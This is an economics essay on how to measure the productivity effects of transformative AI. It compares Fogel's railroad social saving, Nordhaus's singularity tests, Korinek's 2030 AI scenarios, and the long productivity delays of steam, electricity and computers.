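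Fixing the date of the task list solves most of the problem. Karnofsky did this in 2016, when one of his examples of transformative AI was a system that could do the tasks that then made up most of the world's full-time jobs, at a cost similar to employing people. But this test still measures capability rather than economic effect. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked economists to assume AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and work out what would follow. Ben Jones, one of the contributors, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption could still hold back innovation. An economy could therefore have AI that meets a capability threshold and still grow at an ordinary rate.

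### What would have happened without the technology

Fast growth doesn't show that a particular technology caused it. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022, according to the International Monetary Fund, because the country had started producing offshore oil. Any estimate of what output would have been without a technology has to assume that people would have used the best available alternative.

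The economic historian Robert Fogel made the classic attempt in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians considered railroads indispensable to American growth. Fogel asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same agricultural goods between the same places by river, canal and wagon. He called the difference the social saving:

social saving = goods carried by rail × (cost per unit by the best alternative − cost per unit by rail)

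For long-distance shipments from the Midwest to the East and South, water transport was cheaper than rail, so comparing freight rates alone gave railroads a social saving of minus $38 million. Fogel then added $111 million for costs that the rates left out, such as lost cargo, extra loading, wagon trips to the water and public spending on canals, which brought the total to $73 million. The largest of these costs, $48 million, was for the bigger stocks merchants would have had to hold because boats were slow and canals froze. Shorter trips from farms to local markets added $248 million, because wagons were expensive. The combined saving was about 2.7 percent of the national product, and Fogel thought even that was too high, since without railroads Americans would have dug more canals and shipped less.

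A gain of 2.7 percent, spread over the sixty years from 1830, adds less than 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. By this measure, one of the most famous technologies in history falls far short of every threshold.

The main objection is that Fogel changed the cost of transport and held the rest of the economy fixed. Cheap transport also let factories serve larger markets, moved workers and capital to better locations, and made some inventions worth developing. These knock-on effects define a general-purpose technology. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later estimated how railroads affected manufacturing counties by widening their markets, allowing for the fact that many of those counties had been using too little labour and capital. They concluded that American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railroads. Spread over the same sixty years, that is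 roughly half a point a year, which is ten times Fogel's figure but still less than Syverson's 1 to 1.5 points.

Both estimates depend on which alternative the technology is compared with, and so would any estimate for generative AI. A programmer without an AI assistant still has a search engine and existing code libraries, so the assistant should be compared with those tools. But an estimate of AI's social saving that counted only cheaper programming would repeat Fogel's omission by leaving out any product that firms developed only because programming had become cheap.

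### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel Prize, looked for early signs of growth far above the historical range. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in the ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. Output growth follows a version of the growth-accounting identity in which all technical progress makes capital more efficient:

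growth of output = α × (growth of capital + growth of its efficiency) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour)

If the elasticity is above one, firms respond to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of their costs on it, and α, capital's share of income, rises towards one. Each improvement in computing then raises output by more. Some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again, and the scarcity of labour matters less and less. If the elasticity is below one, α shrinks towards zero, and even very fast progress in computing eventually stops mattering. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that became 10 percent more efficient each year. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then exploded after about 70 years.

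He then checked American data, mostly up to 2014, for six signs.

| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Accelerating productivity growth | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent in 2000–14 |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
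| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | No: the ratio fell slowly |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but computer hardware's share had recently fallen |
| Fast TFP growth outside information technology, a sign that official figures miss its improvement | No broad pattern |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. If the American share kept following its trend since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and he repeated that conclusion in the version published in 2021.

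He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products with fast productivity growth, which would raise overall growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, products whose prices fell fastest generally took a slightly smaller share of budgets. This slowed consumption growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose as its prices fell.

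The tests are useful but not equally informative. Capital's share can also rise because of housing, market power or measurement error, as Nordhaus partly acknowledges. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the 2021 article, one commenter objects that the method relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong built-in assumptions. The simulation supports some of this criticism. In its first few decades, the simulated economy would show ordinary growth and a slowly rising capital share, much like the United States in 2014, and a straight-line projection from that period would put the acceleration too late.

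Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six indicators, with set rules for how strongly each one points to a takeoff. It treats positive readings as consistent with explosive growth but not as proof that it is coming. The most direct indicator, TFP growth, has changed little since Nordhaus wrote. US TFP grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, slightly less than its 2000–14 average.

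### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues' model makes it possible to compare the thresholds within one economy. They vary how many tasks AI can affect by 2030, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity on each one, and how far it replaces workers instead of helping them. They don't assign probabilities to the results, which cover only cognitive work and leave out rapid progress in robotics.

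| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 0 | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

The modest scenario adds 0.4 points to GDP growth, less than half of what Syverson's ordinary general-purpose technology adds to productivity growth. The substantial scenario adds 3.4 points in 2030, far more than that technology, if only for a year. By comparison, American growth in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, was 4.7 percent. But TFP growth in the substantial scenario is only 2.3 times its normal rate, so AI would still not be transformative by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition, which Korinek co-wrote.

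In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity grows at more than seven times its normal rate, and Korinek and colleagues say the consequences go well beyond those of any event in history. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Growth of 15.4 percent is still below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent and about half of Open Philanthropy's 30 percent. AI affects 30 percent of tasks, far below Khosla's threshold.

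Nordhaus's capital-share test would detect this scenario quickly. Capital's share rises by almost 15 percentage points between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, about nine times as fast as the trend he found. In the substantial scenario it rises by 4 points, a little over twice as fast as that trend, which would be much harder to distinguish from a rise with other causes.

Most of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from AI spreading through existing tasks and from the investment that follows. The growth rate of new ideas rises only from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, because physical tasks continue to limit research. Once AI had spread through the tasks it could do, growth in this model would slow again unless AI became capable of more. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some ways that better research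 could speed up automation.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. GDP figures to date would be nearly the same on the extreme path as on the modest one.

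## How long steam and electricity took to raise productivity

Steam and electricity did little for national productivity for decades after they went on sale. This delay is the main historical reason for expecting large gains from AI to come late, if they come. Steam's gains came late mostly because it needed a better engine, and electricity's mostly because it needed cheap power and new factories.

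### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to British labour productivity between 1760 and 1910. The estimate includes capital deepening from more steam equipment per worker and total factor productivity (TFP) growth from providing steam power and transport more cheaply.

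For factory and mine engines, he calculated the TFP part much as Fogel calculated the social saving of railroads. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Multiplying that saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, this adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

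| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total added to yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

At these rates, steam raised labour productivity by only about 1 percent over the seventy years to 1830 and by about 28 percent over the next eighty. The period when it contributed most to productivity growth began about eighty years after Watt's patent.

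Early steam engines burned too much coal. Newcomen engines used about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour, and Watt's later engines used 12.5. High-pressure engines cut that to 5 pounds in the mid-19th century and 2 in the early 20th. Until the mid-19th century, water power was often cheaper, and in 1830 it still supplied as much horsepower as steam. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, had tried high pressure early in the century. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so high pressure did not pay for them until the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Steamships had a similar problem, because the coal for a long voyage took up cargo space. As late as 1870, steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles did not pay.

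The length of the delay therefore depends on the starting point. The peak began about eighty years after Watt's patent but less than ten years after the Lancashire boiler.

Steam's effect was also smaller than its reputation suggests. At its peak, it added 0.41 points a year, less than half of the 1 to 1.5 points that Syverson attributes to earlier general-purpose technologies. Fogel would have left out capital deepening, on the grounds that investors could have earned a normal return elsewhere, and that would cut the peak to 0.21 points. But Crafts did not count spillovers, which are gains to other businesses that the makers and owners of engines could not charge for. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, study a likely source of spillovers, the Corliss engine, which was efficient and gave smoother power. Water power had tied American manufacturers to places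 with suitable rivers, and steam let them move to cities. Crafts thinks spillovers were probably larger after 1850 than before, so including them would raise the total without shortening the delay.

### Electricity in the American factory

The best-known account of electricity's delay comes from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, but *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors supplied less than half a percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of that decade.

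*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories of the time ran on shafts and belts. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines and up through holes in the ceiling to other floors. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

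At first, owners replaced only the engine. By 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had put electric motors in its basement, near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but it drove the looms the same way as before.

From the late 1890s, more factories used group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that powered a group of machines. This reduced the energy wasted on turning idle shafts, but firms often just added the motors to their existing equipment.

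The largest gains came with unit drive, which put a motor on each machine. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories no longer needed such strong walls, and firms could build on a single storey. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster and with less backtracking. Managers could change one department without shutting down the rest.

| Main change under way | Approximate period | Electric share of factory power |
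|---|---|---|
| Motors turn the old shafts | 1880s and 1890s | under 0.5% in the late 1880s, 5% in 1899 |
| Group drive spreads | late 1890s to 1910s | 11% in 1904, 38% around 1914, just over 50% in 1919 |
| Unit drive spreads | 1920s | nearly 80% in 1929 |

The stages overlapped, and some older plants were still turning long shafts with electric motors in the 1960s. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) explain that many firms didn't redesign until they built new plants in the 1920s, because scrapping a factory that still worked was seldom profitable. Cheap power also came late. David reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920, as large regional power companies took over from small generators.

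### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919, and by 5.3 percent a year over the next decade. According to the figures Devine uses, output rose by 64 percent from 1919 to 1929, with 5 percent fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital. Output per unit of capital rose by about half in that decade, after halving over the previous forty years.

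Productivity grew much less in the rest of the economy. The economist John Kendrick estimated that over the decade TFP grew 76 percent in manufacturing, 14 percent in farming and 22 percent in the private economy as a whole. His estimates differ slightly from the annual rates above.

There is good evidence that electricity contributed to the surge. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright also found that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, and David's earlier work linked the surge to unit drive in particular.

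But the labor market was changing too. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, helped by electric power but distinct from it. David and Wright think technology alone doesn't adequately explain the change, so electricity shouldn't get credit for the whole 5-point jump.

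Britain and Japan offer a partial check. British manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and output per unit of capital rose in every manufacturing group. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2 percent a year to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2 percent. However, another set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer the first set partly because it fits the history of electrification.

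Both countries also electrified their factories faster than the United States once they started. They could copy a mature technology, and many small Japanese workshops went straight from hand tools to electric motors. The delay measured in the pioneering country may therefore overstate the delay in countries that adopt the technology later.

### Electrification and information technology

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compare electrification with information technology (IT) in the United States. They start each era in the year when the technology reached a 1 percent share in the median industry. That was 1894 for electricity, measured as a share of horsepower, and 1971 for IT, measured as a share of the capital stock. The electrification era ended around 1930, when adoption levelled off, while IT was still spreading when they wrote.

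By their measures, electricity spread faster and more evenly than IT. Electricity adoption stopped accelerating by about 1905, eleven years into its era, while IT adoption kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years into its own. Manufacturing industries electrified at about the same time as one another. IT had passed 5 percent of the capital stock in six of 62 sectors by 1975, while some sectors hardly adopted it before 1985. Households took up electricity and personal computers at about the same pace.

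Prices fell far more for IT than for electricity. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the 20th century, and computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the price of electricity leaves out improvements in motors.

David reached different conclusions about speed. The electric share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 to 38 percent. By his projection, computers' share of the services that businesses get from their equipment made nearly the same rise in 18 years. But when he counted only the motors that drove machinery on the factory floor, their share grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, almost exactly the rate for computers from 1979 to 1997. So IT spread more slowly than electricity, faster, or at the same speed, depending on the measure. Claims that AI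 is spreading faster than any earlier technology also depend on the measure used.

In both eras, productivity growth was slower at first than in the decades before, and the slowdown was worse in the IT era. Jovanovic and Rousseau take this as support for the view that a new general-purpose technology brings disruption first and faster growth later. But they also say the decline began more than ten years before 1971, so IT may have prolonged it but can't have started it.

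They also argued that growth in the first half of the 21st century would be higher than in the 1950s and 1960s. At the halfway point, that forecast looks too optimistic. US output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year between 1950 and 1972, according to David's figures. It grew much more slowly in the 2010s, and has again since mid-2022.

### How much weight the cases can bear

*Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and IT, but economists first noticed the pattern in these same cases. These technologies are also famous because they succeeded. A technology that spread widely but never raised productivity much would have looked similar in its first decades, and few people would now study it as a general-purpose technology.

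A long wait is therefore compatible with later success but doesn't predict it. In 1990, David used the history of electricity to argue that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. He later stressed that this did not mean a surge in productivity had to follow.

The estimates also depend on patchy records. Britain's horsepower data are incomplete between 1800 and 1838 and again after 1870, and the cost of steam power is based on a typical Lancashire mill. For 1800–30, Crafts had to assume that only Cornish engines became more efficient. The working-paper version of his study, Crafts (2003), left out steamships and put steam's contribution after 1870 at 0.21 points a year instead of 0.31. Steam's contribution peaks late in both versions, but the estimates are not precise to two decimal places.

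### What adoption figures would have shown

Between 1904 and 1919, the electric share of American factory power rose from 11 to just over 50 percent, but manufacturing total factor productivity barely grew in the last ten of those years. It surged later, as the share rose from 50 to 80 percent.

Part of the reason is arithmetic, because, as David points out, a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after it is more than halfway adopted. Suppose a new method halves the cost of making a product that used to cost $100. When the method's share of production rises from 10 to 20 percent, the average cost falls from $95 to $90, a productivity gain of 5.6 percent. When its share rises from 60 to 70 percent, the average cost falls from $70 to $65, a gain of 7.7 percent. A technology's share also tends to rise by the most percentage points a year around the middle of its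 adoption.

Electricity's 50 percent was its share of all the power that factories used, so it measured how much of the work the technology did. The share of workers who use AI, also about half, doesn't measure that, so it doesn't show that AI has reached the same point. The executives in the NBER study used AI for the equivalent of roughly 4 percent of a 40-hour week, which is closer to electricity's position in 1899.

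Adoption rates are also uninformative once a technology is already widely used. In 1870, steam already supplied 90 percent of the horsepower Britain got from steam, water and wind, so its share had little room to grow. But total steam power rose almost fivefold by 1907, and stationary engines made their largest contribution to growth in that period. Only a measure of how intensively steam was used would have detected this change.

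Even a good measure of how intensively a business uses a technology may not show whether it has reorganised. A survey in 1895 would have counted the Taftville mill as electrified, and its motors used plenty of power, but they turned shafts as the old engines had. A count of motors on individual machines would have been more informative, because factories with such motors were free to change their layout. Sytsma suggests that AI could require a similar redesign of organisations. If so, the number of messages a company sends to a chatbot matters less than whether it has changed who does what, and in what order.

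## Computers and the productivity paradox

"You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity ..." Robert Solow wrote in July 1987. He made the remark in passing in *We'd Better Watch Out*, his New York Times review of *Manufacturing Matters*, a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman argued that programmable machines had revolutionized manufacturing, but said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow answered that everyone felt there had been a revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan.

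*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998) reports that US labour productivity growth fell from 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 percent a year afterwards. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent. Meanwhile, computers were spreading. About one in four American workers was likely to use one in mid-1987, according to a figure in The New York Review of Books, and about one in two a decade or so later.

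Computers came too late to have started the slowdown. The puzzle is why so much spending on them did not speed growth up again.

### Too small a share of the economy

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, argued in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994) that businesses did not yet own enough computers to make much difference. In growth accounting, an input's contribution to output growth is its share of income times its own growth rate. They put computers' share of income at only 0.9 percent, so if the stock of computers grows by 25 percent in a year, it contributes 0.009 × 25, or about 0.2 percentage points. Their estimate for 1980–92 was similar, at 0.21 points a year out of total growth of 2.27 percent. Including software and computer-related labour raised the contribution to 0.40 points for 1987–93.

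Nobody can observe what a firm earns from its computers, so Oliner and Sichel inferred it. They assumed that firms invest until every kind of equipment earns the same return after costs. For a computer, those costs include a rapid loss of value:

income from computers = (net return + depreciation + yearly fall in price) × value of computers

For personal computers in 1997, they later put these rates at about 4, 30 and 34 percent. A $1,000 computer therefore had to earn $680 in a year to match the 4 percent return on other equipment. If computers earned more than that, the method would understate their contribution. When Oliner and Sichel tested this possibility in 1994, the contribution of hardware rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

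The arithmetic explains why computers added little as an input. But as Triplett points out, growth accounting keeps the contribution of computers separate from TFP, so it can't explain why TFP grew so slowly. Anyone who expected computers to make whole businesses more efficient still had reason to be puzzled.

### Output that the statistics missed

The economist Zvi Griliches thought computers had raised productivity but that the gains did not show up in the statistics. More than 70 percent of private computer investment went to trade, finance and other services, where statisticians have the most trouble measuring output.

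According to research that Triplett cites, a cash machine handled a transaction for about half the cost of a human teller, but customers made about twice as many transactions, so banks saved little. The main benefit was convenience, which did not count as output because banks usually did not charge for it.

Measuring services better would not necessarily reveal faster growth, however. Triplett preferred some alternative measures of bank output to the official ones, but output did not seem to grow any faster by those measures. Manufacturers of stone, clay and glass also invested heavily in computers and had weak TFP growth, although their output is easier to measure.

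Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it worsened after 1973, because a constant error would have lowered measured growth equally before and after that date. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed the US consumer price index in the 1990s, concluded that errors in the prices of services made inflation look about 0.4 percentage points a year too high. Even if all of that error had appeared after 1973, it would explain less than a quarter of the 1.8-point fall in labour productivity growth. Triplett judged that mismeasurement probably hid some of the computer's benefits but was too small to resolve the paradox.

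He also questioned the impression that innovation had sped up, because people tended to count new products instead of calculating their rate of growth. The average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products in the second period, but the selection had quadrupled in the first and only doubled in the second.

### Waste and gains at rivals' expense

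Perhaps computers were less productive than their buyers believed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1998 that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before completion. Firms also had to replace working machines every few years and retrain staff on new software. Triplett suspected that the time employees lost to these changes cost more than the software, though few firms recorded it.

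Computers could also help one firm at another's expense. A trader who gets information faster than everyone else makes more money, but mostly from other traders. Timothy Bresnahan, Paul Milgrom and Jonathan Paul concluded in 1992 that better information in the stock market changed who received the gains without increasing the total.

If this were the main effect of computers, firms that invested heavily in them would outperform their rivals, but industries that did so would grow no faster than others. Economists could not test this prediction properly until they had industry data for the late 1990s.

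### Gains that had not arrived yet

Another explanation, based on David's comparison with electric motors, was that computers needed more time to raise productivity. Triplett doubted the comparison because the price of computing power had fallen far faster than the price of electricity had.

According to Triplett, price affected how early each technology replaced older ones. Electricity was expensive at first, so factories that had water power kept using that, and electricity spread mainly where water power was unavailable. It replaced the older sources only later. Computers became cheap so quickly that they replaced mechanical calculators early. Businesses also computerised their most valuable tasks first, so each new use tended to be worth less than the last. On this view, there was no reason to expect a large delayed gain from computers.

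One weakness of the argument is that it treats each use of a computer separately. A company may be unable to reorganise its warehouses or supply chain until computers are cheap enough to put everywhere and connect. The most valuable use could then come late, even though each early use was worth less than the one before. US productivity growth had also been faster for more than two years by the time Triplett published his paper in May 1998.

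### The acceleration after 1995

Output per hour in US business outside farming grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 1999, compared with 1.4 percent from 1973 to 1995, according to *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?* (Stiroh, 2001). *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) estimates that the fall in computer prices also sped up, from 15 percent a year in 1990–95 to 28 percent in 1995–98.

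Firms responded by buying far more computers. Oliner and Sichel had found little effect from computers in 1994, but when they repeated the exercise in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they found a large one. Between 1991–95 and 1996–99, hardware's share of income rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and the yearly growth of the hardware stock rose from 17.5 to 36 percent. Multiplying share by growth gives a contribution to yearly output growth of about 0.25 percentage points in the first period and 0.65 in the second.

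The two teams broke down the acceleration in labour productivity as follows, in percentage points a year.

| Source of the acceleration | Oliner and Sichel (1991–95 to 1996–99) | Jorgenson and Stiroh (1990–95 to 1995–98) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.50, of which IT 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Labour quality | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| TFP growth | 0.69, of which computers and chips 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Total | about 1.05 | about 1.0 |

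Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to IT, with 0.46 percentage points coming from the use of IT and 0.26 from more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them.

Although the two teams agree, the estimates are quite uncertain. Oliner and Sichel estimated that the use of computer hardware alone added 0.62 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–99. Jorgenson and Stiroh's figure for 1995–98 was 0.46, partly because they measured a broader economy that included the services of homes and household goods. Karl Whelan got 0.82 for 1996–98 by assuming that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them.

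Michael Kiley's estimate for 1985–98 was −0.27. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and in his model this disruption reduced output by more than the existing computers added. Oliner and Sichel thought this exaggerated the disruption from installation, since computer systems need a lot of support even when they are no longer new. All four estimates used growth accounting or a close variant, so most of the range comes from assumptions that were hard to test with the available data.

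### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise productivity in the industry that makes them and in the industries that use them. A chipmaker that gets more computing power from the same workers and machines raises total factor productivity (TFP). An insurer that buys the resulting cheaper computers raises its output per worker through capital deepening. Its own TFP rises only if it gets more from the computers than growth accounting assumes, for instance by copying other firms' discoveries about how to use them.

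Oliner and Sichel used prices to estimate chipmakers' efficiency gains. If the price of chips falls while the cost of labour and materials doesn't, chipmakers must either be getting more efficient or accepting lower profits. Intel's profit margin averaged 25 percent in 1996–99, up from 20 percent in 1990–95, which suggests chipmakers were getting more efficient.

In 1996–99, implied TFP growth was about 16 percent a year in computer manufacturing and 45 percent in chipmaking. Each industry made up only about 1 percent of business output, but together they accounted for half of all TFP growth outside farming, or 0.63 of 1.25 percentage points a year. A country that imported its computers would have missed this part of the growth.

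The size of these gains depends on quality-adjusted prices, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced for computers in 1985. Griliches noted that "no other high-tech product had received parallel treatment". The national accounts may therefore have captured progress in computers much better than in other products.

Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence of benefits to users beyond capital deepening. The internet, the most visible technology of the period, also contributed little to growth at first. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales for 1999 and assumed that selling online saved 10 percent of the cost. The savings came to about $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output. Spread over four years, that adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

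### Gordon's dissent

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in June 1999 that using computers had added nothing to the acceleration. His case rested on a short calculation, which Oliner and Sichel reproduce with updated figures. From 1972 to 1995, computer makers accounted for 0.9 percent of output and their labour productivity grew by 25.1 percent a year. From late 1995 to 1999, the figures were 1.5 and 35.1 percent:

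(0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

Gordon then estimated how much of the acceleration would last. He removed the part he attributed to the business cycle, since output per hour often rises when demand is strong, and the part due to changes in how statisticians measured prices. The remainder was also about 0.3 points. Computer makers accounted for all of it, so he found no lasting acceleration in the rest of the economy.

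Four months later, the government revised the national accounts. With the new data, Gordon's estimate of the lasting acceleration rose to about 0.5 points. His original conclusion no longer held, because 0.2 points of that acceleration had to come from outside computer manufacturing.

Oliner and Sichel did not settle the disagreement about the business cycle, because they had explained the whole increase in productivity growth without trying to separate the temporary part. The 2001 recession provided a test, because a gain that depended on strong demand should have faded. Instead, output per hour rose by about 2 percent over the year, much more than is usual in a recession.

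Gordon also argued in 2000 that computers did not measure up to the great inventions of the past, such as electricity. The boom's early end supported that argument more than his calculation did.

### Evidence from industries

Stiroh compared 61 American industries to see whether productivity growth had increased more in those that used IT most. Productivity grew faster in 1995–99 than in 1987–95 in 38 of them. Growth rose by 2.1 percentage points in retail and 1.0 point in wholesale trade, so the acceleration extended beyond computer manufacturing.

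He measured how heavily an industry relied on IT by the share of its capital services that came from computers, software and communications equipment. Productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster in the IT-intensive industries than in the others, where growth hardly accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers only moved profits between firms in the same industry. It also counts against a purely cyclical explanation, since strong demand would have had to favour just the industries with the most computers.

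Stiroh also found that industries that invested heavily in IT in the early 1990s later had the largest accelerations in productivity growth. The link was stronger when he measured investment over a longer period. He thought it unlikely that firms had bought computers because they already expected to become more productive. Such firms would presumably have bought more of other inputs too, and only IT investment consistently predicted later gains. He acknowledged that his comparison did not fully separate cause from effect.

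His results seem to conflict with his work with Jorgenson, which found slow productivity growth in finance and services, two of the heaviest users of IT. But growth can be slow and still have sped up. In Stiroh's data, productivity growth in services rose from 0.4 percent a year to only 1.2 percent in 1995–99. Capital deepening could also raise output per hour in these industries without raising their TFP. Later research found some TFP gains among users. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites work by John Fernald and Shanthi Ramnath, who linked these gains to industries where firms reorganised production around IT.

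### Evidence from firms

Company records showed an effect before the national statistics did. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, a 2000 draft by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, covers about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994, before the national acceleration began. It compares growth in each firm's computer stock with growth in its output, first over one year and then over longer periods.

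Computers made a positive and statistically significant contribution to productivity over one year. In the version of the study that Brynjolfsson and Hitt published in 2003, which covered 527 firms, the one-year contribution was about what an ordinary investment would produce. The contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years.

The benefits of computers depend heavily on how long one waits, which suggests that computers don't produce them alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were also making slower and larger investments, such as redesigning jobs and processes, and that the long-run gains came from combining these with computers. Such spending can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

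In 2002 they and Bresnahan tested this more directly, using data from about 300 large firms on how they organised work. Computer use was more strongly associated with higher productivity in firms that also used teams and gave employees more authority to make decisions. These firms also tended to employ more skilled workers.

Both studies are limited to large firms, and well-managed companies may be better at choosing computers, organising work and raising output. A firm can also gain by taking business from a competitor. Stiroh's industry comparison is less exposed to this last problem, and it shows a similar delay.

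### Why the boom ended

The investment boom of the late 1990s depended partly on conditions that could not last. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, traces the faster fall in computer prices to 1995, when competition shortened the interval between generations of chips from three years to two. Prices could keep falling that fast only while chipmakers kept up the pace. The boom also relied on hours of work growing faster than the labour force, which could not continue once unemployment was low.

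Technology investment fell sharply after the stock market crash of 2000, but productivity kept growing quickly for several more years. IT contributed less to this growth than before, and more of it came from TFP outside the IT-producing industries. This fits Stiroh's finding that gains follow investment with a delay. Productivity growth then slowed around 2004. In the figures Chad Syverson used in 2017, US labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015.

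Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made IT or used it heavily. He interpreted this as a return to normal after an unusual decade, with computers having raised the level of productivity but not permanently raised its growth rate. The forecasts of 2000 were only partly right. Oliner and Sichel expected much of IT's contribution to last for several years, and it did, but the faster growth ended within five years.

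In a 2014 paper, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues asked whether the Solow paradox had returned. They compared American manufacturing industries up to 2009, excluding those that made computers. They found little evidence that productivity grew faster in industries that used IT heavily than in others after the late 1990s. Where output per hour did rise faster, output fell and employment fell even faster.

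A technology that makes production cheaper should let an industry cut its prices and sell more, so the fall in output is surprising. It weakens the case that computers transformed manufacturing in general, but it doesn't contradict the gains in retail and wholesale trade, which the study did not cover. Imports were also taking customers from many American manufacturers in those years, which makes the fall harder to interpret.

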